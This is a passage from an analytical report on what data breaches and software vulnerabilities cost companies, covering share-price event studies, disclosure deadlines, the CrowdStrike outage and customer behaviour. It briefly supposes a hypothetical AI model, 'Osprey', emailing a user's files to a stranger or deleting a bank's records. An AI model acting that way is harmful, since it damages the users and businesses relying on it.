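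Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali did not apply the same corrections. They checked their result with a different model of normal returns but kept the same kind of test. The corrections would probably make little difference, though. Their t-statistic of −2.22 matches the value calculated from the spread of returns across the 776 incidents, so it already allows for extra volatility around the news. Correlation between firms should also matter little, because only about one pair of incidents in 500 would have overlapping event windows if the incidents were spread evenly over 11 years. However, the result is close to the significance threshold. With the alternative model, the three-day loss was 0.27% and t was −2.0.

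The two teams also selected incidents differently. Maréchal and colleagues excluded companies worth less than $300 million and generally required two months between incidents at the same firm. In the larger sample, 584 of the 776 incidents were repeats at companies that had already been attacked. Shares lost an average of 0.14% after these repeat attacks, which was not statistically significant, and 0.79% after the 192 first attacks. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that investors have already allowed for further attacks after the first. However, the difference between the two averages falls slightly short of statistical significance by the usual standards.

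The study's other comparisons are weaker than they look. Share prices fell 0.41% around the time of news in widely read outlets, against 0.05% for news with less reach, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 18 incidents counted as severe. Their losses were larger than those from other incidents on the day of the news (0.50% against 0.14%) but smaller over three days (0.23% against 0.30%). Firms with above-average scores for their data privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than other firms, after allowing for size, profitability and similar factors. The researchers attribute this to investors feeling let down when a firm with a good reputation fails, but investors may also have already valued firms with poor policies less highly.

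The dollar figures warrant more caution than the percentages. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali calculated an average three-day loss of $619 million by multiplying the average percentage loss by the average market value of $206 billion. This works only if large and small companies lose similar percentages, but in their study, the smaller half of companies lost 0.79% after news in widely read outlets and the larger half lost 0.06%. Since the largest companies account for most of the market value, the average dollar loss was probably well below $619 million.

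### Data breaches and health companies

Maréchal and colleagues divided their incidents by type and found an average loss of about 1.3% for data breaches. This estimate was significant at the 10% level with one estimation method and at the 5% level with another. No other type had a significant effect, including ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment.

The researchers tested 11 types of incident, so about one could be expected to pass a 10% significance test by chance. The overall average was also no longer significant under a stricter test than the one they used for the separate types. The finding is more credible than an isolated result because Campbell and colleagues had reported the same distinction two decades earlier with different companies. But Gordon and colleagues found the opposite in the years between, so the evidence that investors penalize data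 breaches in particular is suggestive at best.

Maréchal and colleagues convert the 1.3% into an average loss of $1.9 billion per data breach. The median loss was $105 million. A few companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars raise the average far above the median, so the median is more useful to a manager at a more ordinary firm.

Their figure for health companies, a loss of 5.2%, is even less certain. Its t-statistic was −1.59, which is not significant even at the 10% level, though the researchers report that it became significant in a simpler version of the calculation. Dividing their total dollar loss by their average loss implies only about ten incidents at health companies. With the second method of estimation, the effect of being a health company turned positive, but the combination of a health company and a data breach had a large negative effect. With either method, the relevant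 coefficients add up to a loss of 5% to 7% for a data breach at a health company. A large penalty is plausible because medical records are sensitive and US law regulates them strictly, but about ten incidents are too few to establish its size.

### Whether the loss lasts

A loss that disappears within a month would matter little to most shareholders. Acquisti and colleagues found that share prices fell by a statistically significant amount on the day companies announced that they had exposed personal data. The loss grew the next day, then shrank and lost significance. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found lower returns and heavier trading after unexpected security breaches. According to Maréchal and colleagues, the fall in returns was significant only on the day after the announcement.

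Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali estimated a loss of 0.30% over three days, 0.39% over 11 days and 0.19% over 21 days. Only the three-day estimate was significant at the 5% level. The 11-day estimate was larger but less precise. The lack of significance over the longer periods does not show that prices recovered, because the results are compatible with both a full recovery after three weeks and no recovery at all.

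In *Do security breaches matter?*, Michel, Oded and Shaked (2020) examined breaches at US-listed companies between 2005 and 2017 and found that shares typically fell before the announcement and rose afterwards, often by more than they had fallen. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (2019), gives the period as 10 days before the news to 20 days after it. They attribute the early fall to leaks, since executives know about a breach before the public does, and the later rise to confidence that the company will improve its security.

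The pattern generally appeared only among the 85 of 344 breaches that were announced in the mainstream media. The paper's explanation is that companies controlled the timing in those cases, so insiders could trade ahead of a known date. That is doubtful as a general rule, because newspapers also report breaches that companies would rather have kept quiet. The early fall could also reflect earlier coverage. If a specialist website reported a breach a few days before a major newspaper did, the market's reaction to the first report would look like a leak before the second.

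Other samples do not show the same sequence. In the 11-day window that Maréchal and colleagues examined, shares rose before the incident, fell for up to three days after it and then changed little. The total change was close to zero only because of the earlier rise. They think this may reflect the rapid growth of technology companies, which made up most of their sample. The 20-day rebound after breaches was therefore found in one group of cases, and a company could not safely plan on it.

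Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) measured returns over the longest period and found a buy-and-hold abnormal return of −3.5% in the year after a breach, several times the usual three-day loss. If this estimate is right, studies that cover only a few days miss most of the loss. Prices might fall slowly because investors learn only gradually about lost customers and legal costs.

An error of just 0.014 percentage points a day in the expected return could account for the whole −3.5%. In addition, Lending and colleagues related the likelihood of a breach to how well companies were governed, and a badly governed company might have underperformed that year without a breach. The −3.5% is therefore better read as a description of how breached companies performed than as an estimate of the breaches' effect.

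The rebound and the one-year loss could both be real. Shares might rise in the first month, when the worst fears prove wrong, and drift down later as the costs arrive. However, the two findings come from different samples, and neither is firmly established by itself.

### Europe, and the trouble with famous cases

Almost all of this research concerns the United States, where large databases of breaches are easy to obtain. For *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021) had to collect European cases largely by hand and ended up with 45 announcements from 2017 to 2019. After they removed one extreme case, the average abnormal return from the day of the news to two days later was +0.1%. For the 33 breaches of personal data, it was −0.1%. Neither figure was statistically significant.

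The one exception the study emphasises is Spain, where four breaches preceded an average two-day loss of about 1%, with a t-statistic of −5.2. It suggests that active enforcement by the Spanish data protection authority may have made investors more sensitive to breaches. But four losses can be similar by coincidence and so produce a large t-statistic, particularly when researchers examine 14 national markets or indices. The same study found that shares in three makers and sellers of everyday consumer goods rose by 1.6% after breaches, with a t-statistic of 8.0, although breaches are unlikely to benefit such companies.

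Ford and colleagues recorded the most extreme three-day abnormal return, −75%, for Travelex, a currency exchange company. The company later went into administration, a form of insolvency, and cited both the cyberattack and the pandemic. Including Travelex would have changed the European average from +0.1% to about −1.6%. Leaving it out gives a better picture of the typical breach but removes the outcome a board of directors would most want to avoid, so the near-zero average does not rule out a small chance of ruin.

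Famous breaches are a poor guide to what a breach usually costs because they tend to be the worst cases. The 2017 breach at Equifax exposed the personal data of 147 million people, the company's shares fell sharply, and its chief executive resigned. Equifax is a credit reporting company, so the attackers had taken the data it sells. Most breaches involve far fewer people and data that are less central to the business. About a quarter of the 344 breaches in the study by Michel and colleagues appeared in the mainstream media. Those that go unreported tend to be smaller or to involve less valuable data, according to IAPP's *Do data breaches hurt the bottom line?*, a privacy association's account of the research.

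People also tend to remember the fall in a company's share price but not what happened afterwards. ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, let criminals obtain more than 163,000 consumer credit reports in one of the best-known breaches of the 2000s. Its shares fell about 18% within a few weeks, from $46.01 to $37.64. Acquisti and colleagues report that the shares were back at their old price a year later. Shareholders may not have recovered everything, since the shares might have risen over that year without the breach, but the 18% fall alone would greatly overstate the lasting damage.

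## Software vulnerabilities: share prices and vendors' repairs

A company that suffers a data breach is usually the victim of a theft, even if it had guarded the data badly. A company whose software has a vulnerability made a faulty product and sold it, and the first people to suffer are the customers who run it. The vendor feels their losses only to the extent that they come back to it as lost sales, a damaged reputation or lawsuits. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, express this as a formula:

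Vendor's cost = cost of the patch + λ × customers' losses

A vendor bears a share, λ, of the losses that a flaw causes its customers. Suppose a flaw costs Tarnfield's customers $500 million, and Tarnfield spends $5 million on a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw. If λ is 0.1, Tarnfield loses $55 million, about a ninth of what its customers lose. Most software licences limit the vendor's liability, which helps keep λ low.

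Most model failures fit this pattern better than that of a data breach. When Osprey emails a user's files to a stranger or deletes a bank's records, Tarnfield made the product, but someone else is harmed first. Research on software vendors is therefore the closest precedent, although a model's flaw, unlike most software flaws, may have no complete fix.

### What vendors lose on the day

Telang and Wattal collected 146 announcements of security flaws at 18 listed vendors between January 1999 and May 2004. They searched national newspapers, news wires, the technology site News.com and the advisories of CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. They left out flaws in shared protocols, which no single vendor had caused, and announcements that coincided with a merger or stock split. They fitted the market model to 160 days of returns, using the Nasdaq index as the market, and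 measured the abnormal return only on the day of the announcement.

Vendors lost 0.63% on average that day, and chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme only 1% of the time (p = 0.01). The test may overstate the certainty because it used volatility from earlier in each period, when volatility was lower. But 64% of the announcements had a negative abnormal return, which is unlikely by chance, and removing the most extreme tenth of cases at each end reduced the average loss only to 0.53%.

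The result is much less clear over longer windows. The loss was 0.65% over two days and 0.47% over three, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Telang and Wattal conclude that the market absorbed the news quickly. Over 11 days the loss was 0.8%, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.5% to a gain of 0.9%, so these data can't show whether the shares recovered.

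The average loss was $0.86 billion per announcement. Microsoft accounted for nearly half of the sample. Its shares fell by an average of only 0.28%, which was not statistically significant, but the company was so large that this came to $0.92 billion. The overall average therefore depends heavily on falls at one company that may have been due to chance.

Telang and Wattal also compared different kinds of flaw, first using simple averages and then using a regression that controlled for the vendor, the period and the flaws' other characteristics.

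| Comparison | Average loss, first group | Average loss, second group | Extra loss of first group in the regression | p-value in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws and others | 0.76% | 0.04% | 0.60 points | 0.10 |
| No patch yet and patch available | 1.49% | 0.37% | 0.83 points | 0.04 |
| Flaws that could give access or expose data, and flaws that could only disrupt a service | 0.78% | 0.23% | 0.76 points | 0.06 |
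| Found by an outsider and found by the vendor | 0.47% | 0.95% | 0.50 points | 0.16 |

Only the lack of a patch is statistically significant at the 5% level. About three-quarters of the flaws had a patch when they became public. (The paper gives this share as both 24% and 76%, but only 76% reproduces the overall average.) A patch limits customers' losses and signals to investors that the vendor has the problem under control. An AI developer that can make a failure rarer but cannot eliminate it would fall somewhere between vendors with a patch and those without one.

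The version of the study published in 2007 adds that vendors lose more if they are small or their market is competitive. This fits the formula, since λ should be higher when customers can easily switch to another supplier.

### Flaws found by vendors and by outsiders

Telang and Wattal expected investors to react less harshly when vendors found their own flaws. On average, though, the loss was 0.95% for flaws found by the vendor and 0.47% for those found by outsiders. The regression showed the reverse, as losses were 0.5 percentage points larger for flaws found by outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they conclude that markets do not punish a vendor more severely when a third party finds the flaw.

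The data don't support so strong a claim. In the simple comparison, the published p-values imply that flaws found by vendors could have cost anywhere from about 1.8 points more to 0.9 points less than the others. In the regression, flaws found by outsiders could have cost up to 1.2 points more, which is nearly twice the average loss in the whole study.

The reversal is also hard to explain. Before running the regression, Telang and Wattal suggested that the apparent disadvantage of vendors' own disclosures might disappear, because vendors usually announce a flaw together with a patch. But losses are smaller when there is a patch, so controlling for patches should have made vendors' own disclosures look even worse. Differences between companies or periods presumably changed the sign, which is another reason not to put much weight on either result.

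It is also unclear what the groups contain, because the paper switches between who discovered a flaw and who disclosed it, and these are often different. An outside researcher may tell the vendor privately and let the vendor announce the flaw, so a flaw discovered by an outsider can still be disclosed voluntarily.

Every flaw in the sample became public, so even a perfect comparison of the two groups would not reveal the disclosure penalty. If the loss were the same whoever revealed a flaw, a vendor would expect to lose more by reporting it than by staying silent, unless the flaw was certain to be exposed anyway. With a loss of 0.63% of the vendor's market value and an even chance of exposure, the penalty would be about 0.3% of market value.

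Telang and Wattal similarly suggest that vendors may be better off keeping quiet about a flaw, including the repair in a larger update without describing it, and announcing the flaw only if somebody else does.

However, their own results on patches can support the opposite advice. A vendor that plans its announcement can have a patch ready, while a vendor that an outsider exposes without warning often cannot. If the losses are 0.37% in the first case and 1.49% in the second, reporting is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is above about 25%. The regression does not capture this advantage because it holds patch availability constant when it compares disclosures by vendors and outsiders. These are rough averages, and the 0.37% is not statistically significant, but the calculation shows that the data give little support to the advice to keep quiet.

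Attackers might also find the flaw first, which is the outcome a silent vendor has most reason to fear. The study provides very little evidence about this outcome because hackers had discovered none of the flaws in its sample, according to the conference version, *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors* (2005).

### Later studies and monthly patching

Newspapers report only a small fraction of software flaws. Anwar, Khormali and colleagues (*Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, 2020) started instead from 101,580 entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue, and matched them to 202 listed companies. They trained a neural network to predict each company's share price, then compared the prediction with the actual price on the day of disclosure and the next two trading days. They report an adverse effect on 155 of the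 202 companies.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anwar and colleagues counted a company as affected if the combined effect of its flaws was negative on any of the three days, however small the effect. If each day's movement were an independent coin toss, chance alone would produce at least one fall 88% of the time. If each day's movement adds to the previous day's, as share prices do, the figure is about 69%. The observed 77% lies between these two chance rates. They also found only a weak correlation, of about 0.1, between a flaw's severity and its effect on the share price.

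Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, provide the most useful recent estimate. They studied flaws in the products of 66 software companies between 2006 and 2023 and found an average loss of 0.22% to 0.27% over three days, depending on the model of normal returns. The loss was statistically significant, and share prices did not fall significantly further over the following quarter. This three-day loss is about half the one Telang and Wattal measured, though their estimate was too imprecise to establish a decline.

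Repetition may explain part of the decline in share-price reactions, if there was one. In Telang and Wattal's regression, announcements in the year after September 2001 lowered vendors' share prices by two percentage points more than announcements in 2003–04, the mildest period. Telang and Wattal wondered whether such news had become commonplace. In October 2003, early in that mild period, Microsoft began releasing its security patches on a fixed day each month, and other large vendors later adopted regular schedules. Investors who expect Microsoft to announce a batch of flaws on the second Tuesday of each month learn something new only if the batch is worse than usual.

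The results for Microsoft are consistent with this, since Anwar and colleagues estimated an average effect of about zero across more than 5,000 flaws in its products. But none of these studies tests the explanation directly by comparing scheduled announcements with emergency ones. A flat share price on patch day also doesn't mean that flaws cost the vendor nothing, because investors may already have accounted for the cost of regular flaws.

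Ottonello and Rizzo's sample also differs from ordinary patch-day news. It combines advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, with a government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are by definition worse than most. The safest reading is that investors mostly ignore routine flaws but still react a little to serious ones.

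The same study shows that much of the harm falls on the software companies' customers. Their shares did not react significantly when a flaw became public, but lost 0.6% to 0.8% over the following quarter, after adjusting for risk. Their sales growth and investment also declined. When attackers used a flaw against a customer, that customer's shares lost 1.1% to 1.3% within three days. Ottonello and Rizzo think investors are slow to work out which companies depend on which software.

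Their measure of dependence is crude because it treats a company as exposed if it buys anything from the vendor, whether or not it uses the faulty product. This would normally make the measured effect smaller, so the harm to users of the product could be larger than estimated. Even if it is not, the customers' combined loss can easily exceed the vendor's, because there are many customers and their percentage loss is larger. The vendor's share price would not show that loss.

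### Telling the vendor first

A vendor that bears only a small part of the harm from a flaw may be slow to repair it. People who find flaws have argued for decades about how to get vendors to repair them faster. Immediate publication puts the most pressure on the vendor and lets customers protect themselves, but it also gives attackers the details before a repair exists. Telling only the vendor avoids that danger but removes most of the pressure.

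The usual compromise is a private report with a deadline. The researcher describes the flaw to the vendor or to a coordinating body, the vendor confirms it and writes a patch, and the researcher publishes once the patch is out or the deadline has passed. In the early 2000s a group of 11 large software vendors recommended a 30-day deadline, and CERT typically allowed 45 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which now coordinates many disclosures, may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, even without a patch.

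A disclosure deadline gives a cooperative vendor the chance to announce the flaw and the repair together. In Telang and Wattal's data, vendors' share prices fell less when flaws were announced this way. The deadline also prevents a slow vendor from keeping the flaw secret by doing nothing.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) measured how much publishing a flaw speeds up its repair. They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, which ran a mailing list where anyone could publish a flaw immediately. This let them compare how quickly vendors patched flaws with and without public knowledge of them. They used survival analysis, a method developed to study how long patients live, and treated a flaw as surviving until the vendor patched it.

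Publication made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance each day of finishing a patch for a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be unpatched after 34 days. Publication would raise the daily chance to 4.74%, and half would then be patched within about 14 days. In the study's actual data, instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final version of the study, published in 2010, gives essentially the same estimate, describing the increase as nearly two and a half times.

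Vendors also repaired severe flaws faster, and open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, repaired flaws faster than companies that keep their code secret. Vendors were slower to repair flaws that CERT had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT had better lines of communication with vendors and that its analysis of the flaws helped them.

The raw data appear to contradict the main result. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, plotted the same researchers' data without adjustments and found that the survival curve contradicted the popular belief that publication speeds up repairs. One possible reason is that finders report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors repair dangerous flaws quickly anyway. Privately reported flaws would then be repaired faster because they were more severe. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity,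 so their estimate deserves more weight than the raw curve. But because flaws were not assigned to publication at random, the estimate depends on how well they measured severity and the other differences between published and secret flaws.

The estimate may also understate the effect of deadlines. A vendor that knows it has 45 days before a flaw is published may work faster from the first day. In a comparison of secret and published flaws, that faster work makes secrecy look more effective, although the threat of publication caused it.

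A faster patch protects customers only if they install it, and many don't. Ottonello and Rizzo cite a report by the security company Tenable that only 10% of organisations repaired all their known flaws within a year. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread through a flaw in database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Ottonello and Rizzo also found that companies exposed to a newly published flaw suffered more cyberattacks in the following quarter, though minor flaws had no such effect. Their data begin when a flaw becomes public, so they cannot show how many of these attacks secrecy would have prevented.

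This part of the precedent does not fully apply to AI. A developer that hosts its own model can update it for every user at once, without waiting for them to install a patch. But a deadline is most useful when the vendor can finish the repair in time. If further training only makes a failure rarer, the developer and the researcher may disagree about when the repair is finished.

### The CrowdStrike outage

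Updating every customer at once is also risky. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security software company, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers restart repeatedly. There was no attacker and no one stole any data, but flights stopped, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost their systems. S&P Global reported Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

CrowdStrike's shares had closed at $343.05 the day before. According to Fortune (2024), they fell as low as $270.08 before the market opened, then climbed back above $310 that morning. Gulf Business' *CrowdStrike chaos could prompt rethink among customers* reported that they ended the day down more than 11%. If a share's ordinary daily noise is 3%, an 11% fall has a t-statistic of about −3.7, so this is one of the rare single events that an event study can distinguish from chance.

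Only about half of CrowdStrike's early share-price loss came on the first day. Claims Journal's *CrowdStrike Earnings to Shed Light on Fallout From Global Windows Outage* (2024) put the total decline by 27 August at about 20%, or $20 billion. Over the same weeks, shares in its rivals SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks rose 25.4% and 8.3%, probably in part because investors expected them to win some of CrowdStrike's customers.

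Analysts disagreed about how much the failure should lower the share price. Morningstar called the initial fall "overly punitive", partly because the update was not a security breach. Deutsche Bank's analysts at first saw a chance to buy a good share cheaply, but soon wrote that they had come to appreciate how serious the disruption was. If investors need several weeks to understand a failure, a study that measures only the first three days may miss much of their reaction.

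The shares were back above their pre-outage price before the end of 2024 and set new records in 2025. They might have risen further without the outage, but the recovery suggests that many of the customer losses and ruinous lawsuits investors had feared in August did not happen.

The outage fits poorly with the earlier finding that flaws which only disrupt a service cost vendors little. This is probably because a vulnerability announcement concerns harm that might happen, to customers who might never notice it, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had all been harmed already, on the same morning, and knew whose product was responsible. Cyware's *CrowdStrike Disruption Direct Losses to Reach $5.4B for Fortune 500, Study Finds* (2024) cites an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix of at least $5.4 billion in direct losses at the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike's market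 value temporarily fell by several times that amount, although the estimate leaves out smaller and foreign customers.

CrowdStrike also could not choose whether to disclose the failure, because millions of screens had already gone blank or were restarting. The 20% fall in its share price therefore reflects the cost of the failure and can't be used to estimate the disclosure penalty. An AI developer would face the same situation if an update to its model broke thousands of customers' systems overnight. A flaw that its own staff found in testing would be much more like the vulnerabilities Telang and Wattal studied, and the developer could still choose whether to disclose it.

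## What customers and breached firms do afterwards

When a company's shares fall after a breach, investors are partly guessing how many customers it will lose. Researchers can check these guesses against card payments, hospital records and website activity logs. What customers say they will do, whether they leave and how much they spend if they stay are separate questions. For example, many customers may say in surveys that they will leave a company, yet its sales may hardly change.

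### What people say about leaving

Many people say in surveys that they would avoid or leave a healthcare provider after a breach, but fewer seem to do so. TransUnion's *Nearly Seven in 10 Patients Would Avoid Healthcare Providers* gives its main result in the title, though TransUnion sells services to breached organisations. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) cites a 2012 survey in which 57% of people said they would want a new provider if theirs lost their medical records. It also cites later surveys by the same firm, the Ponemon Institute, which found that 71% had rarely ended a relationship with a breached provider. Many thought breaches were unavoidable or that finding a comparable provider was too difficult.

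Questions about what people have already done are more informative than questions about what they would do. Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2015 for the research organisation RAND (*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 2016). A quarter remembered receiving notice of a breach in the previous year. Only 11% of those affected said they had stopped dealing with the company.

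Even 11% probably overstates how many customers leave because of a breach. Some of those customers would have left anyway, and people are more likely to remember a notice that upset them. But the figure leaves out customers who stayed and bought less.

### Leaving and spending less

After a breach, a company can lose more sales from customers who stay but spend modestly less than from the few who leave. Suppose a retailer has a million customers who each spend $500 a year. If 2% of them leave, it loses $10 million in annual sales. If the remaining 980,000 each spend 10% less, it loses another $49 million.

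How long each reaction lasts matters just as much.

| Reaction | Lost sales in the first year | Lost sales over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of customers leave for good | $10m | $50m |
| The rest spend 10% less for good | $49m | $245m |
| The rest spend 10% less for three months | $12m | $12m |

If the fall in spending lasts only three months, the departures become the larger loss after about 15 months. The five-year figure of $50 million for departures is too high for most retailers because some of those customers would have left later anyway. If a fifth of customers normally leave each year, the departures cost about $34 million over five years.

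A study that covers only a few weeks would detect the temporary fall in spending but could easily miss a 2% loss of customers. Behavioural studies therefore need to cover a long period and include a good comparison group.

### What customers did

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) examines a multichannel retailer that had lost the data of only some of its customers, which provided an unusually good comparison group. The paper uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in spending among customers whose data had leaked with the change among the rest. Affected customers spent significantly less, but they also moved some of their purchases to channels that the breach had not touched. Regular customers reacted less than occasional ones, and the effect faded over time.

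*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that digital payments on an Indian food delivery platform fell 9% relative to cash immediately after a breach. The gap disappeared within three months, and few customers joined or left because of the breach. Agarwal has elsewhere put the fall at 4.6% to 7.5% and reported that cash payments increased. By paying in cash, customers could protect their card details without giving up the service. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

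The breach of a matchmaking site for people seeking affairs is a harder test, because exposure could end a user's marriage. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg had no unaffected users to compare with, so they matched each group of users with people who had joined earlier, to account for the usual changes in activity during a membership. After the breach, users became less likely to search and send messages, and much more likely to delete their photos. By the third week, their behaviour showed signs of returning to normal. Users may have felt that the damage was already done, since leaving the site would not remove their names from the leaked files.

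A breach at a hospitality company exposed more than 380 million customer records. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* found that the company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

### A retailer with a rival nearby

The clearest negative result comes from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing its customers' card details. They took 56 million card numbers over several months. When Home Depot warned investors later that month, it mentioned the costs of lawsuits and repairs but not the loss of customers.

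The Home Depot breach affected every store, so *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared stores by how easily their customers could go elsewhere. Of the 302 stores in the study, 188 were within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, those stores should have lost more business than the other 114. The study used 20 weeks of debit card payments processed by one large bank.

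The study found no difference in sales and an insignificant 1% difference in visits, in favour of the stores near a competitor. Changing the three-mile limit to anything between one and six miles did not alter the conclusion.

However, the sales estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 16% fall to a 19% rise, so Home Depot could have lost substantial business without the study detecting it. The visits estimate is more informative because it rules out a relative fall of more than about 5%. Neither estimate would capture a reaction that was equally strong at both groups of stores, such as customers everywhere postponing a new kitchen or starting to pay in cash, because the comparison would cancel it out.

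### Patients and repeated breaches

Hospitals hold very sensitive data, but patients cannot always choose another hospital. Kwon and Johnson matched US hospitals that had reported breaches with similar hospitals that had not, giving a sample of 761. They compared outpatient visits and admissions in the 12 months before and after each breach and found no significant effect on either.

Repeated breaches seemed to matter more. Among hospitals with a medium share of their local market, those with more breaches over three years lost significantly more patients. The effect was not significant for very small or dominant hospitals. Kwon and Johnson regard the medium-share markets as the competitive ones, where patients have comparable alternatives.

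Taken literally, the estimates mean that each additional breach reduced admissions by about 46%, and by 63% in competitive markets. Some drop is plausible, but it is hard to believe that half of a hospital's inpatients would go elsewhere because of leaked records. Mergers, closures or errors in the reported patient numbers might explain such large estimates and, if so, may also explain their statistical significance.

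Other studies suggest a smaller and earlier reaction. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, describes research on breaches at 12 California hospitals. Affected patients reduced their visits by 4.65% on average, and the effect became insignificant after a year. Patients with several chronic conditions reacted less, presumably because skipping appointments was more dangerous for them. A fall of that size is consistent with Kwon and Johnson's null result for the first year, because it is well within their margins of error. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes a study by Ke, Wang and Foutz that used location data to detect patients changing providers.

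A hospital can also lose patients because an attack disables its computers and reduces the number it can treat. Healthcare Dive reports that emergency visits and inpatient admissions at California hospitals fell by more than 8% in the week after a ransomware attack and by more than 16% in the second week, while emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose. These falls therefore reflect an outage rather than a loss of trust.

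### Why most customers stay

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble of moving to another supplier. On a social network they are mostly social, because a user who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) studied Facebook users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app had harvested the data of 87 million people for political advertising. In April 2018, Facebook set up a page where users could check whether they were affected. The researchers surveyed 380 users shortly before and after the page appeared, of whom 104 turned out to be victims.

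Compared with other users, victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24 points. When 183 of the users answered again six months later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Trust seems to have recovered, but about half of the original difference remained in the belief that Facebook had broken its obligations to them, and the follow-up sample was too small to show that this difference had disappeared. The comparison also doesn't capture any anger that victims and other users shared.

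In a follow-up experiment, 653 people imagined belonging to a fictional network that had lost their data. Some read that most of their friends used only that network, while others read that their friends were spread across several. The first group scored 1.21 points higher on their intention to stay, but also reported more inner conflict about staying. They might have been more attached to the network even without a breach, so the difference does not measure forgiveness. The conflict suggests that customers can stay without being satisfied. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* warns companies not to mistake staying for satisfaction.

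Evidence from Home Depot stores near a Lowe's suggests that having an alternative is not enough to make customers leave. The alternative also has to look safer. Target, another retailer, had been breached less than a year earlier, and customers who had read about it had little reason to think that Lowe's would protect their cards any better. Hydari and colleagues similarly argue that one breach barely changes what a customer expects of the company in future.

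Customers also have less reason to leave if someone else pays for the harm. US law generally makes the card issuer prove that a disputed payment was authorised, so Home Depot's customers could expect their banks to absorb most fraudulent charges. In the RAND survey, 32% of those affected reported no cost, even counting inconvenience. But RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016) reports that just under 6% of people who had ever received a notice valued the inconvenience at $10,000 or more.

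People who fear harm from a breach may protect themselves in ways that do not hurt the company. After criminals stole taxpayers' data from the state of South Carolina, some of those affected monitored their credit files or blocked access to them. According to *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (2017), they kept using their credit cards and did not change lenders. The lenders were not at fault, so this is weak evidence about whether customers stay loyal to a breached company, but it shows that worried people do not always spend less.

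How customers respond may also depend on which emotion they feel. In The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, researchers report that angry customers tend to complain, while frightened ones are more likely to leave. If so, a company that counts complaints after a breach may overlook the customers it is losing.

### Sales, deposits and credit ratings

Studies of individual companies cannot show what usually happens, so some researchers look at the accounts of many breached firms. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found larger losses than most of the customer studies suggest. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper, reports that annual sales growth fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points when firms lost customers' personal data. For a retailer with $500 million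 in sales, that would mean $16 million in lost sales in the first year.

The two results are compatible, because a drop of that size is well within the Home Depot study's margin of error for sales. But Richardson and colleagues found little or no effect on sales, so the average effect is still in dispute.

Maréchal and colleagues report that Lending and colleagues found that breached banks lost a significant amount of deposits and other breached companies had large falls in sales. As with these firms' one-year share returns, the breach may not be the cause, because badly governed companies may lose customers for other reasons.

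*Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, a master's thesis by Ferrari, examined 177 breaches at listed US companies and found that sales could even rise in the quarter of the announcement, unless the stolen data was very sensitive. Ferrari suggests that the news acted as free advertising. Seasonal changes are a simpler possible explanation, because the thesis compares sales with those of the previous quarter. It also excluded extreme cases, which may have included the companies that customers punished most. Sales did fall in the financial and medical sectors, where customers have more to lose.

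Profits are a poor measure of customer loss because they also reflect the other costs of a breach. Target's profit fell by almost half in the quarter when it disclosed the theft of customers' card details in 2013, according to TriplePundit. Fewer people shopped there, but Target also had to pay for its response to the theft and set money aside for legal claims. It eventually faced more than 140 lawsuits.

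Lenders may penalise a company even if its customers do not. Kamiya and colleagues found that companies' credit ratings fell after attacks. A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a lower rating usually makes borrowing more expensive. Evidence from local governments is mixed. Andreadis and colleagues found that US municipalities had to offer higher interest on new bonds when the news reported more cyberattacks in their county, but Jensen and Paine (2023) found no immediate change in the bond yields of municipalities hit by ransomware.

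### What breached firms change

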